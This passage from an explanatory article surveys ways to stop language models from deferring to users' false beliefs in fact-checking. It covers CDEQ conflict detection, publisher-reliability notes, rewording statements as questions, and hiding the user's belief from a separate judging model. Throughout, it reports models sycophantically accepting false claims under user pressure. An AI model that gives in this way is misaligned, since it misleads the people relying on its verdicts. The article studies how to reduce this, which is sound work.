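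The experiment also never put pressure and evidence in the same prompt, which is the situation that matters most for fact-checking. It can't show whether a trained model would keep the verdict "refuted" when NASA's page is in the prompt and the user insists that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. And the evidence was always right, so a model that followed every note would get a perfect score for updating. A developer who trained for that score could end up with a model that follows inaccurate pages as readily as accurate ones.

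### Looking up the disputed fact

Other remedies change the system around the model and leave the model itself unchanged. Yuxuan Li and colleagues built one such system, Conflict Detection Enhanced Query (CDEQ), for cases where the user's passage contradicts the retrieved one.

CDEQ splits both passages into sentences and has ChatGPT find pairs that contradict each other. It breaks those sentences into single facts and looks each one up on Google. It scores each fact by the quality of the sources and how well they match the fact, then combines these scores into a score for each passage. The final prompt still contains both passages, along with their scores and a statement of which is more reliable.

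With CDEQ, the gap between Llama3-8B's error rate when the user was wrong and its error rate when the database was wrong fell from 15.4 points to 5.3. Two simpler remedies did less well. Fine-tuning Llama2-7B on about 900 examples helped with obviously unsuitable answers but not enough with plausible ones. Asking a model to choose the more credible passage before answering shifted its reliance from the user to the database without improving its judgement, so errors fell when the user was wrong but rose when the database was wrong.

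The test favoured Google search because the researchers had invented the false answers, so the web was unlikely to support them. A search for a popular myth would also find pages that repeat it. CDEQ should in principle work when the user states a belief in one sentence instead of providing a passage, but the researchers didn't test that either.

The extra searches also take time. CDEQ needs 4.3 seconds per question, by the researchers' partly estimated figures, which is about ten times as long as asking the model to reason step by step. A developer could reserve it for questions where models are most likely to give in. Ping and colleagues found that the tendency to accept a false medical claim varied more between questions than between models. When the user objected after the answer, the odds of a model accepting the claim were about 16 times as high for a highly vulnerable question as for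 an average one, and 5.6 times as high for a highly vulnerable model as for an average one. A developer could start with questions about risk factors and how common a disease is, where models gave in most often.

### Notes on where the evidence comes from

When retrieved pages disagree, a system can take into account how reliable their publishers are. Ge and colleagues tried this on 611 claims for which Google returned pages on both sides, using publisher ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. They used the ratings to remove unreliable pages before ranking, move reliable passages up the ranking, or add a note about the publisher beside each passage in the prompt.

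About 80% of the claims were false, so a system that always said "no" would be right 80% of the time. The table therefore gives macro-F1, which averages a score for the true claims and a score for the false ones. Always answering "no" would score about 44%.

| Use of the ratings | Llama-3.1 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1% | 70.8% |
| Remove unreliable pages | 66.3% | 71.0% |
| Rank by relevance and reliability | 62.8% | 67.8% |
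| Add a note to each passage | 68.0% | 73.1% |

The notes helped by about 2 points, while the new ranking made the results worse. Ge and colleagues suggest that the most reliable publishers don't always have the most relevant passage, and that a model may need to have a misleading page in its prompt to identify what is wrong with it. A note leaves the page there for the model to assess. However, the notes depend on good ratings, and people are not reliable raters. The researchers' annotators rated 69.8% of the misleading sources that the website had flagged as unreliable as trustworthy.

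No user stated a belief in this experiment, but a system could add a similar note to a user's statement, saying that it came without evidence. The model could then at least compare the statement with the pages on the same terms. Bronder's "unchecked" label on a false record didn't help, though, so such a note would need testing before anyone relied on it.

### Turning a belief into a question

Users can also change their wording before the model judges a claim. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that one ChatGPT user suggested asking neutral questions that don't hint at the preferred answer. This takes no extra work, but people have to suspect that their beliefs might be wrong before they check them.

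A system can reword users' messages for them. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask don't tell*, studied how the form of a message affects sycophancy. According to a summary of the paper, sycophancy was much higher in response to statements than to questions, and it rose with the certainty the user expressed. Converting statements into questions before answering them reduced sycophancy more reliably than instructing the model not to be sycophantic. The UK AI Security Institute's post about the paper, also titled *Ask Don't Tell*, defines sycophancy broadly enough to include validation and flattery, so the benefit for factual verdicts could be larger or smaller.

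The question has to be neutral, unlike "Why is the Great Wall visible from the Moon?", which assumes the claim is true. Rewording can also change the claim. For example, "visible from the Moon" might become "visible from space", which has a different answer if space includes low orbit. A careful system would keep the original claim and compare it with the reworded version before searching.

Whether the original message stays in the prompt also matters. If the model rewrites the message and then answers in the same conversation, its input still includes the user's statement of certainty. Using one component to write the question and another to answer it keeps the user's belief out of the second component's input.

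### Judging the claim without the belief

A system built this way would extract the claim from the user's message, search for evidence, and reach a verdict without showing the judging model what the user believes. Another component could read the original message and write a reply that addresses the user's mistake. The belief couldn't sway the verdict, provided the component writing the search queries didn't see it either. The judging model would respond to documents as before, because its training and instructions would be the same.

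In the closest test, Yuxuan Li and colleagues hid who had supplied each passage but left both passages in the prompt, a weaker intervention than removing the user's view altogether. Hiding the sources helped Mistral pick the more credible passage but didn't consistently help the other four models.

Experiments that include a prompt with no user belief better indicate what the design could achieve, because the judging model would see that kind of prompt. In the health experiment by Amirshahi and colleagues, a user's mistaken belief lowered the models' scores by an average of 4 points when they had a helpful document, and hiding the belief would have prevented that loss.

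The Chinese study also shows that hiding the user's belief can reduce accuracy. For Qwen with reasoning on, hiding it would gain 5.2 points of accuracy with mistaken users and lose 9.7 with correct ones, so it would raise overall accuracy only if fewer than about 35% of users were right. Hiding the belief looks better when counting wrong answers, since it would prevent 12.1 per 100 questions from mistaken users and add 3.6 per 100 from correct ones. However, Liu and colleagues gave the models no documents, and good documents should make a correct user's help less necessary.

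The loss is greatest when the user knows something the documents don't contain. Suppose the documents leave a 30% chance that a bridge has closed. If a user says it has closed and their word has a likelihood ratio of 2, the chance rises to 46%, which is still too low to call the claim true. If the user works at the bridge, the ratio might be 20, which would raise the chance to 90%. A judge that never saw the user's message would return the wrong verdict if the bridge had closed. But the system can't simply trust such a user, because anyone can claim to work there.

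A partial solution is to hide the user's conviction but keep anything the system can check. If a user writes, "I'm sure the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, because astronauts have photographed it," the system could drop "I'm sure" and search for the photographs. It would find the ones Leroy Chiao took from the International Space Station. The judge could then return "refuted", and the system could reply that the photographs are real but were taken from low Earth orbit.

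The system would have to be careful how it passed on the user's text. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, the same text usually corrected more answers when labelled as a reference note than when labelled as the user's claim. If the label has the same effect on false text, presenting the user's words as a reference would give their mistakes more influence. It would be safer to use the user's words to guide the search and let the judge see only what the search finds.

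Objections after the verdict would need the same treatment. If the model that writes the reply can also change the verdict, a user can talk it out of a correct answer in the next message. The system could instead send any new evidence to a fresh judge and keep the verdict when the objection contains none. This would prevent it from giving in to unsupported objections, as long as it could tell evidence from insistence, but it would also miss the mistakes that a model sometimes finds when a user merely asks it to look again. None of the studies described here tested such a system.
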